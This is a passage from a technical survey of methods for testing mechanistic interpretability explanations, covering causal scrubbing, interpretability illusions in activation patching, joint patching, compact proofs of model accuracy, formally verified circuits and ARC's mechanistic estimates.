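The other test concerned induction heads in language models. If "A B" has appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". In a two-layer model without MLPs, the standard explanation is that a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and a head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed the earlier "A". On web text where this strategy was likely to help, the explanation recovered only 35% of the loss.

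Redwood Research then revised the explanation. In the new version, the second-layer head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. It also used more information from the first layer, including from three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised explanation recovered 86%.

Part of that increase may have come from the hypothesis claiming less. Each route added to the explanation rules out some swaps, which leaves fewer that could hurt performance. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that treats the whole network as one unexplained step permits no harmful swaps and recovers all of the performance. The percentage recovered therefore means little without a description of how detailed the hypothesis was.

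### Hypotheses that scrubbing cannot separate

Causal scrubbing uses a hypothesis only to decide which inputs agree on each variable. Two hypotheses that group the inputs in the same way therefore permit exactly the same swaps and get the same score. For example, if a and b are positive, causal scrubbing can't distinguish the hypothesis that some activations represent a + b from the hypothesis that they represent (a + b)².

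Scrubbing also cannot show which procedure a region of the network uses if the hypothesis describes that region as one step with a certain input-output map. Adding b to a directly and counting up from a in b steps have the same map, so both hypotheses pass or fail together. Scrubbing can separate them only if the researcher breaks the step into smaller ones and links each to its own activations. It separates Left from Right in this way because their stored values group the inputs differently.

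False hypotheses can also pass because the loss is an average. Suppose a network should say whether two coins match, but it answers "yes" whenever the first coin shows heads. It is right half the time. A researcher who believes it looks only at the second coin will swap inputs that agree on the second coin. The network is still right half the time, so the average loss does not change even though individual answers do. Redwood Research describes less artificial cases, such as a hypothesis that leaves out a part of the network that lowers performance on the tested inputs by suppressing a useful rule. It suggests letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis in whatever way changes the result most.

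Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote in a review that the method's main contribution was its negative results, which led Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months afterwards. Shlegeris thinks nobody has yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and would rather judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform practical tasks. In the comments, another researcher agreed that explanations tend to score badly but reported that the account of addition modulo 113 had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. This fits the pattern so far, in which explanations of very small networks do well on the strictest tests while other explanations turn out to have gaps.

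### Swaps that act through unused pathways

The most prominent objection to distributed alignment search is that a swap can succeed by making the network do something it never normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit passes information about x to the output. The first also varies with x but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

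To swap along a direction v of length 1, a researcher changes only the part of h that lies along v:

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h′ comes from the source input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping along the third unit gives h = (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units gives h = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. The variation in the first unit has pushed the second away from zero and opened a dormant pathway. Judged by the output alone, this direction represents x just as well as the unit that actually carries it.

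Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Some heads in that circuit send the name movers a signal that determines whether they avoid the first or the second name in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that carries this signal in each of two places. One was an MLP layer that contributes little to the task, according to Wang and colleagues. The other was the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs, which later layers take as input.

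The swaps should make the network choose the wrong name. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the right name's lead has disappeared, and a negative figure means it has grown.

| What the swap replaced | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
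| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer did not reduce the lead, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, as expected if the direction worked through a dormant pathway. Many such directions can exist because at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect downstream. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

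### The reply from the method's developers

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and attributes what Makelov et al. observed to the geometry of activations. There is no reason to expect the directions in which activations vary to align exactly with the directions that later layers use, so even a genuine representation will usually have a part that cannot affect the output.

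Wu and colleagues argue that the check used by Makelov and colleagues can therefore reject genuine representations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. Wu and colleagues removed the part of that unit's direction that cannot affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remaining direction changed the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5.

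That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The formula for a swap requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives an output of exactly 5. The dormant-pathway direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and both directions reduce to it. The check therefore accepts both and still fails to separate the genuine direction from the dormant one, but not for the reason Wu and colleagues give. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, since rotating the hidden units makes the two directions trade roles.

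The evidence from GPT-2 matters more. Wu and colleagues object that changing 4.2% of answers means the method failed to find the variable, and that a researcher who looked at interchange accuracy would never have accepted the MLP direction. The lead can shrink a lot without any answer changing. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, for example, half of the lead is gone. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. Several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the lead is important even if it takes three of them to change the answer.

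Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. A direction trained only to turn "Rome" into "Paris" may just copy the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

Wu and colleagues have a good point about the choice of score, because a researcher who required high interchange accuracy on new examples would have rejected the MLP direction. They also hold that a dormant pathway would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure, but this does not support a claim that the network implements an algorithm. Such a claim is about what the network does on stated inputs, so a pathway that never carries the signal on those inputs is not part of the implementation. A successful swap shows that a direction can control the answer, but researchers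 need further evidence, such as the effect of replacing the whole component, to show that it normally does.

### What single swaps miss

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) raises a more recent objection to experiments that change one place at a time. Suppose swapping the output of one head changes the answer's logit by 0.5. An explanation of the whole circuit usually assumes that this effect would be the same if an earlier head changed too. The paper shows why swapping one head at a time generally can't test that assumption.

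Take two heads, A and B, where A feeds into B, and summarise their outputs as the numbers a and b. Suppose that normally a = 1 and b = 2a. If the researcher changes A, then B recomputes, so the experiment only reaches states with b = 2a. If the researcher changes B, then A keeps its normal value, so the experiment only reaches states with a = 1. Now consider two hypotheses about the output y:

y = a + b

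y = a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

The extra term is zero whenever a = 1 or b = 2a, so the hypotheses agree on every state that a single swap can reach, and no number of single swaps can distinguish them. But if the researcher sets a = 3 and b = 5 together, the first hypothesis predicts 8 and the second predicts 6.

Kadu and colleagues call such differences the experiment's blind space and calculate its size. Suppose the possible hypotheses are all polynomials of degree three or less in the outputs of k heads. Specifying one takes

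(k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1) / 6

coefficients. If each head's output is a linear function of the earlier ones, plus a constant, single swaps can determine at most 3k + 1 independent combinations of those coefficients. For two heads that is 7 out of 10, so the experiment misses 30.0% of the dimensions. For five heads it is 16 out of 56, and the experiment misses 71.4%.

These percentages describe an idealised class of hypotheses, not the share of real mechanisms that researchers overlook. They also depend on the connection between the heads. If that connection includes a normalisation step like those used in transformers, the smallest hidden term has degree five. If it includes a softmax, no polynomial term can be completely hidden.

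Kadu and colleagues tested real models in 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Single swaps always picked up at least some of every cubic term. But in 171 of the runs, the mean-square signal from the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as large when they changed both places together.

### Changing two places at once

The remedy is joint patching, which changes both places in the same run. To find out whether B's effect depends on A, a researcher needs four outputs. Let Y(u, v) be the output when A has the replacement value u and B has the replacement value v, with 0 meaning that a head keeps its normal value. The contrast

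T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

is zero if changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the example with a = 3 and b = 5, the first hypothesis gives T = 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0. The second gives T = 6 − (−3) − 6 + 3 = 6. Single swaps normally provide only Y(0, v) and Y(0, 0), because changing A alone lets B recompute.

Kadu and colleagues measured T in the indirect-object circuit for the name movers and the earlier heads that signal which name to avoid. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, but the largest deviation for any single combination in a run was typically 17.4%. They repeated the test on 24 new prompts, with limits set in advance, and found small average deviations in all eight sentence types.

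This is reassuring for one well-studied connection, but the experiment tested only whether the two heads' outputs combine additively. The earlier head's main role in the proposed circuit is to change what the name mover writes, and the experiment could not test this because it fixed the name mover's output. Kadu and colleagues still treat the result as exploratory because a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, with most of their effects too close to numerical noise.

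The objection applies to common practice more than to the theory. Causal abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree when several variables change together, which is why the exhaustive test of hierarchical equality included 531,441 swaps with two sources. Causal scrubbing also changes many places at once. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since each additional variable multiplies the number of possible combinations by the number of inputs.

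### From swaps to implementation claims

Swaps most directly support the third of the five claims that "implements" can express, that an internal variable is present and used. If copying in the activations for a + b from many new source inputs produces the predicted sums, those activations carry enough information to determine a + b, and later layers can use that information. The result is more convincing if the researcher didn't have to search for the activations, or if replacing the whole component has the same effect.

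To support the fourth claim, that every step corresponds, the researcher has to swap every variable, both alone and in combination. Swapping a + b into a network that runs Left tests the final addition but not how the network formed a + b. To test that, the researcher also has to swap the activations that carry a or b and check that the stored sum changes as predicted. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality met this standard for its two intermediate variables, but few trained networks have come close to meeting it.

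How much a swap can reveal also depends on which variable is swapped. In the network that adds modulo 113, the claimed algorithm turns the sum a + b into angles at five frequencies. Swapping in all five from another input should produce that input's answer, but many rival algorithms would predict this too. Swapping in only one frequency is more informative. Suppose the original input has the answer 37 and the other input has the answer 45. If the five frequencies have equal weight, swapping in only the frequency k = 35 should lower the logit for 37 from 5 to about 3.0 and raise the logit for 45 from about 1.4 to 3.4. To pass this test, a rival algorithm would have to predict the same unusual mixture.

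Interchange accuracy is weaker evidence for the fifth claim, that nothing else contributes. If a network also holds a memorised table of sums, the table still adds support for the base input's answer after a swap. This narrows the new answer's lead, but accuracy changes only if the base input's answer overtakes it. Causal scrubbing tests the fifth claim more directly by randomising everything that the hypothesis leaves out. Its incomplete scores for parentheses and induction show that something else did contribute.

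## The case for formal proof from the weights

Tests that remove parts of a network, compare it with a program or swap its internal values normally cover only a sample of inputs, so they can miss rare failures. A proof can cover every input in the domain. Researchers know a network's weights exactly, so they can in principle prove theorems about it as they would about any other mathematical object.

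Supporters of this approach also see proof as a test of understanding. Someone who understands the program Left can tell, without running it repeatedly, that it outputs a + b + c for all whole numbers. Similarly, someone who understands a network should be able to prove a guarantee about its behaviour with less work than trying every input. If an explanation doesn't reduce that work, it may not describe how the network operates.

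*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network's internals to prove a minimum level of performance, usually accuracy, without checking each input separately.

### How a verifier works

A compact proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a number above that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one trained network. The record is usually much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of computation in the record.

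Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, describe the calculation as a program called a verifier. It takes the weights θ and an explanation π, and returns a number V(θ, π) that must satisfy

V(θ, π) ≤ accuracy(θ) for every θ and every π

This requirement is called soundness, and it has to hold even if the explanation is wrong. Otherwise someone could submit "the accuracy is 100%" as an explanation, and the verifier would return that figure. A sound verifier uses the explanation to organise the calculation, but it uses the weights to check anything the guarantee depends on.

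Two trivial verifiers are sound without using any explanation. One always returns 0, and the other runs the network on every input. A more useful verifier has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. For each input, find an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one.
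4. Count the inputs on which the margin exceeds the possible loss. Their share of all inputs is the guaranteed accuracy.

To see why this works, let f(z) be the real network's logit for answer z, g(z) the idealised network's, and c the right answer. For any wrong answer z,

f(c) − f(z) = [g(c) − g(z)] − [g(c) − f(c)] − [f(z) − g(z)]

The first bracket is at least the margin from step 2, and the other two add up to at most the loss from step 3. If the margin is larger than the loss, the real network must give the right answer.

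An idealised network that adds modulo 113 with the five frequencies described earlier, all equally weighted, gives the right answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, a margin of 2.4. If each of the real network's logits is within 1 of the idealised value, the margin can shrink by at most 2, so the real network is also right. If the logits can differ by 1.5, the margin could shrink by 3, and the verifier has to count the question as a failure even if the network answers it correctly. A false explanation usually produces an idealised network far from the real one, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy but can never raise it above the true accuracy.

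The verifier saves work only if steps 2 and 3 take less computation than running the network on every input. In the idealised addition network, each logit depends only on a + b − c, so the margin is the same for all 12,769 questions and has to be calculated only once. Wu and colleagues used a similar symmetry for networks that multiply elements of a group. For step 3, the verifier can often derive a limit from the differences between the two networks' weights.

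Gross and colleagues compare such a proof to a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values do the most harm. In the optimal ablation proposed by Li and Janson, the researcher instead chooses the constant that does the least harm. If an explanation passes a pessimal ablation, a lucky choice of replacement values cannot be the reason.

### Why length and tightness grade an explanation

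The tightness of a guarantee is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. Tightness alone is little evidence of understanding, because running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight guarantee. A proof can also be short but uninformative, like the trivial proof that accuracy is at least zero. It is hard to find a short proof of a tight guarantee without using some structure in the network. The better of two explanations should therefore give a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation, or the same guarantee for less.

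Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the tightness of the proven bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the computation the proof requires to measure its simplicity. An evaluation needs both measures, because a complete list of the weights describes the network perfectly without explaining it. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the hypothesis that the whole network is one unexplained step. Compact proofs give that hypothesis no credit because it does not reduce the computation required.

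Gross and colleagues also measure understanding more directly, by counting the values that a proof has to look up because the explanation does not predict them. If a proof treats part of the network as a table with two numbers for each of 64 tokens, that part adds 128 unexplained values to the count.

### Finding the largest of several numbers

The method was tested on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP. The 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all. Across 151 training runs from different random starts, the average accuracy was 99.92%.

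The explanation is that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30 almost all the attention goes to 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Ablating the part of the attention calculation that depends on position left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%.

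Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation. The table gives average results for some of them and the approximate amount of computation they required.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
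| Sub-cubic, combining limits naively | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the attention error | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The cubic proof works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. Among the smaller numbers in a sequence, one does the most harm to the right answer, and the worst case is when that number fills all the remaining places. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network produces its answer), and one other. For 12, 50, 7, 30, it considers sequences made of 50, 30 and 12, and of 50, 30 and 7. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

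Sub-cubic proofs can't check every set of three numbers, so they must use more of the explanation. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, the proofs group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful one is present. If the network might fail in that case, the proof counts the whole group as failures.

The fourth row of the table shows how much a proof's guarantee depends on the way it combines its limits. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can consider only two variables at a time. Minimising the two terms separately lets y take a different value in each. If f is y, g is −y and y ranges from 0 to 10, the true sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −10. A better proof averages g over z and moves that average into the first term, which gives the correct minimum of 0 in this example. This helps when g depends mainly on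 y. In the experiment, a similar adjustment doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

The advantage over brute force grows with longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, trying every sequence would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%, which no amount of random testing could do. It guaranteed 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten.

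The experiments also gave some support to using tightness as a grade. Several proof strategies replace the attention scores with a single pattern in which attention depends only on a number's size. Within each of these strategies, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the pattern more closely. Across strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding gave looser guarantees, because their shorter descriptions of the network leave out more detail. Tightness therefore has to be compared between proofs that require similar amounts of computation.

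### Small errors without structure

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is that small unexplained errors can add up to a very large bound on the total error. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is almost entirely one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. But a proof that replaced each matrix with its own main pattern and assumed the worst about how the leftovers combine gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so its guarantee was worthless.

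A rough calculation shows why. The vectors in these networks have 32 entries, so each matrix multiplication adds up 32 products. If the errors have equal size and random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about √32 ≈ 5.7 times a single error. Unless a proof rules out the errors all having the same sign, its bound must allow for a sum 32 times a single error. The bound then overestimates the error by a factor of about 5.7 for one multiplication and about 180 for the three multiplications that combine four matrices.

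A proof of a better limit must include a reason why the errors cancel. Multiplying out the matrices would show the cancellation directly, but that gives up the saving in computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, understandable reason exists, because the errors behave like noise. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody knew in 2025 how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes building the proof from a sparse crosscoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features. AI systems can now write very long proofs, which makes verifiers easier to produce, but that does not remove the need for a short explanation of why errors cancel.

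### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

The networks that find a maximum have no MLP. An MLP's ReLU neurons are harder to summarise because each can be on or off. Nanda and colleagues' original account of modular addition described what enters and leaves the MLP but did not derive how its neurons work together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derived this for a variant of the network that adds modulo 59 and always attends equally to both numbers.

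For each frequency w, this network averages the points on the circle for a and b:

average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The angle of this point is w(a+b)/2, half the angle needed, so the MLP must double it. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons respond mainly to one frequency, each with its own shift φᵢ. Ignoring the factor in front, neuron i outputs ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)], and its weight on the logit for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φᵢ). The output shift is almost exactly twice the input shift, and the shifts are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

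With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum would become an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side has the doubled angle and is largest at the correct answer. A finite network approximates this integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the integrand's value at φᵢ, and its width comes from the neuron's weights.

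This account lets Yip and colleagues bound the error for all inputs at once. They split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2 and treat the linear half separately. For the |x|/2 half, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the curve can differ from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from φᵢ. Adding up these maximum differences gives a bound that does not depend on a, b or c. They also add an allowance for output shifts that are not exactly double.

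Running the MLP on all 59² = 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications (3,481 × 512 × 128) for its first set of weights alone. The computation needed for the new limit on the integration error grows only with the number of neurons plus the modulus, or 512 + 59.

In the network they studied most closely, the limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the signal's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. For about four fifths of the frequencies in these 100 networks, the actual errors were all below 10%, and the median limit was 40%, compared with 85% from a naive calculation.

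Using the explanation therefore roughly halved the limit, which is evidence that the explanation describes the layer. But an error of half the signal's average size could still put a wrong answer first, so these limits do not guarantee accuracy.

The account also left out part of the calculation at first. It implies that the logits should shrink by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| when a and b are far apart on the circle, but a formula without this factor fitted the logits better, explaining 98% of their variation instead of 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker component in most neurons at twice the main frequency. This component strengthens the right answer when the factor is close to zero. The limit on the main frequencies' error was correct but did not cover this second contribution.

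### Circuits that hold over continuous ranges

Proof can also strengthen the evidence from ablation. Ordinary circuit discovery tests a circuit on a few inputs, using a few replacement values for the parts of the network outside it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a solver to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous range.

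They define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ:

- **Input robustness:** for every input within a small distance of the chosen images, the circuit's output is within δ of the full network's. The parts outside the circuit stay at fixed values, such as zero.
- **Patching robustness:** for the chosen images, the circuit's output stays within δ whatever values the other parts take, as long as the network could produce those values on some input in a stated region.

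To check a circuit, the method joins it to the full network, much as hardware engineers join two designs in a miter, and uses a solver to determine whether their outputs can ever differ by more than δ. The search starts with the full network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the solver proves that the outputs still differ by at most δ.

They compared this with a search that tested only the chosen images. The parts were single neurons for the handwritten digit task and, for the other tasks, filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. The table shows how often the solver found that an ordinary circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout the region around those images.

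| Images | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuit size | Proved circuit size | Ordinary circuits that held | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

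All of the proved circuits held, as the method requires, but most of the ordinary circuits failed close to the images used to find them. Yet the proved circuits averaged fewer than four extra parts on every task. In the patching tests, too, circuits found by zero or mean ablation stayed within the tolerance in only 33% to 63% of cases when the other parts could vary. Validating a circuit with one fixed replacement therefore doesn't show that nearby values would give the same result.

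However, the proof for each circuit covers only a batch of three images and, in the first experiment, small changes to those images. The digit network has only about 10,000 weights. The proved runway circuits keep almost seven of the eight filters, so they simplify the network very little.

A search that removes parts one at a time can stop at a circuit where no single part can be removed but two can be removed together. Hadad and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen if adding parts to a valid circuit always leaves it valid. Their combined guarantee has this property when the patches cover at least the tested inputs and the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region. Under those conditions, the search finds a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed, without testing every group.

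### Does a proof identify the algorithm?

Gross and colleagues prove that a transformer gives the right answer on at least a certain share of inputs. This is weaker than their stated claim to "formally prove that a transformer implements an algorithm". Such a bound on accuracy is the second of the five claims that "implements" can express, but their proofs establish it with more certainty than testing could.

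Proving a network's accuracy doesn't necessarily show how the network works. A brute-force proof is the clearest example, because it establishes accuracy exactly but reveals nothing about the network's steps. Supporters of compact proofs can reasonably reply that a proof's shortness is the evidence for an algorithm, since a short proof has to use some structure in the network. But that structure may have little to do with the claimed algorithm. The cubic proof, which gave the best guarantee apart from brute force, depends mainly on attention taking a weighted average. Every network of the same design does this, whatever it has learned.

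A short proof can even rest on the wrong algorithm. Suppose a network runs Right and a researcher claims that it runs Left. The verifier builds an idealised version of Left and must limit how far its output could be from the real network's. The two programs always give the same output on whole numbers, so a one-line proof guarantees that the difference is zero, even though the claim about the network's steps is false.

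A verifier often compares the weights of the trained network with those of the idealised one. If the two networks used different steps, their weights would usually differ greatly. This comparison is evidence about the algorithm, but it is not part of the final theorem. A theorem about the idealised network alone is even weaker evidence. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised designs for modular addition, built from square waves, cosine waves or both, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. These proofs give no reason to think that a trained network uses one design rather than another.

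Proofs about circuits also leave open which algorithm the network implements. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network whose output always equals its second input, y. It combines six parts by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One part carries y, others carry the first input, x, and others carry x XOR y. The part that carries y is a faithful circuit by itself. So is the pair that carries x and x XOR y, because combining them by XOR gives y. Both circuits are correct on every input, but they describe different procedures.

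A poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation either. In one set of proofs for the maximum-finding networks, Gross and colleagues simplified the direct route from the last number to the output. For the same networks and explanation, one method of bounding the leftover error guaranteed 63.3% accuracy, while a cruder method guaranteed only 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

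This makes the grade depend partly on the researcher's skill. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a rigorous bound is itself informal. Two researchers could write different verifiers for the same explanation and obtain very different guarantees. A sound verifier prevents them from overstating the network's accuracy, but they can still make an explanation look worse than it is.

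### What a proof of every step would require

To prove that a network follows an algorithm step by step, a researcher would need a theorem about the network's intermediate values. The theorem would have to start from a fixed, simple alignment map.

Let h be the network's activations before step i, Fᵢ(h) its activations afterwards, and fᵢ the corresponding step of the algorithm. Let τᵢ be the part of the alignment map that reads the algorithm's variables from the activations after step i. The first condition is that each step matches within a tolerance εᵢ:

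|τᵢ(Fᵢ(h)) − fᵢ(τᵢ₋₁(h))| ≤ εᵢ

This is a worst-case version of the component equivalence that Palumbo and colleagues tested on samples. It would have to hold for the activations that occur on every input in the domain and, to support predictions about swaps, for activations that combine values from different inputs.

The second condition is a limit on how errors build up. If the algorithm's step fᵢ can magnify an incoming difference by at most Lᵢ, the total error Eᵢ after step i satisfies

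Eᵢ ≤ Lᵢ × Eᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

The limit on the final error has to be small enough to leave the right answer in front.

The third condition rules out other contributions. If two sets of activations give the algorithm's variables the same values, the rest of the network must produce nearly the same output from both. Writing Rᵢ for the part of the network after step i, this means

|Rᵢ(h) − Rᵢ(h′)| ≤ δ whenever τᵢ(h) = τᵢ(h′)

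A memorised table of sums that also affects the output would violate this condition if its effect were larger than δ.

Existing work covers parts of this list. The limit for the MLP that adds modulo 59 resembles the first condition for a single step, although the tolerance is large. Patching robustness resembles the third condition, since the circuit's output must stay nearly the same while everything else varies. Neither result connects all the steps of an algorithm.

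For a small enough network, a computer could check these conditions by brute force. The network that adds modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, which form about 163 million pairs for testing swaps. The check would provide evidence about the network's intermediate steps, which a short proof of accuracy does not provide, but it would not be compact. Choosing the tolerances would be hard. The rounding test by Palumbo and colleagues already rules out an exact correspondence, and with looser tolerances, the limit on the final error might exceed the right answer's lead over the other answers.

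## The case for estimates deduced from the weights without proof

A proof has to allow for the worst case, so in the maximum-finding networks, small errors that mostly cancelled in practice could make a guarantee worthless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, accepts a weaker kind of evidence. Its *AlgZoo* (January 2026) treats an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of the network's loss, deduced from the network's structure.

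ARC calls an estimate deduced from the weights without proof a mechanistic estimate. A proof also works from the weights, but in a mechanistic estimate we may presume that two quantities are unrelated when nothing known about the network connects them. We can therefore expect unconnected errors to mostly cancel.

### Deduction without a guarantee

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* contrasts this kind of deduction with random sampling. Suppose a network reads n bits, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tests. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. Mechanistic estimation would give 100/2ⁿ, because it uses the known outputs on those 100 inputs but doesn't assume that the others are similar. It can give 1 only if an explanation shows why the network always outputs 1.

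ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) gives the rule of thumb that one should never assume that behaviour one hasn't seen resembles behaviour one has. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimate must not be based on the assumption that they are correlated in general.

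The main advantage of deduction is that it can estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. Suppose a system fails only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the system's structure implies that the conditions are independent, the failure rate is about 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that rate directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

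The three conditions may not be independent, however. If they always occur together, the true failure rate is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. This error can't occur with a sound verifier, which has to prove everything its guarantee relies on. A mechanistic estimator accounts for such a connection only if its explanation includes it, and nobody can check the estimate by sampling when failures are very rare.

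### Matching random sampling

ARC's first measure of an estimate is its squared error for a given amount of computation, compared with that of random sampling. If the network's output has variance V, averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of V/N. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

ARC conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well. According to its matching sampling principle, every network design has a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as N runs of the network and satisfies

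average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ V/N

for every N. The estimator receives the weights and a suitable explanation, which may be about as long as the weights themselves. The average covers many questions about the same network, such as its accuracy on sequences that begin with a particular number. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

The argument for the conjecture is that a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half of the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the discrepancy arises because different gates reuse the same inputs, an explanation can describe this reuse. If only ten of the input bits affect the output, the explanation can identify them, and the estimator can try all 1,024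 combinations. This argument is an intuition, not a proof, and nobody can prove the conjecture as stated while "mechanistic" remains undefined.

### Counting coincidences

The second measure, surprise accounting, counts how much coincidence remains once someone has the explanation. A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ counts as k bits. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on plus any surprise that remains about the network's performance given the explanation.

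ARC compares this total surprise with the number of bits of optimisation that produced the network. Roughly speaking, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would perform as well, training supplied 40 bits. An explanation gives full understanding if its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits training supplied.

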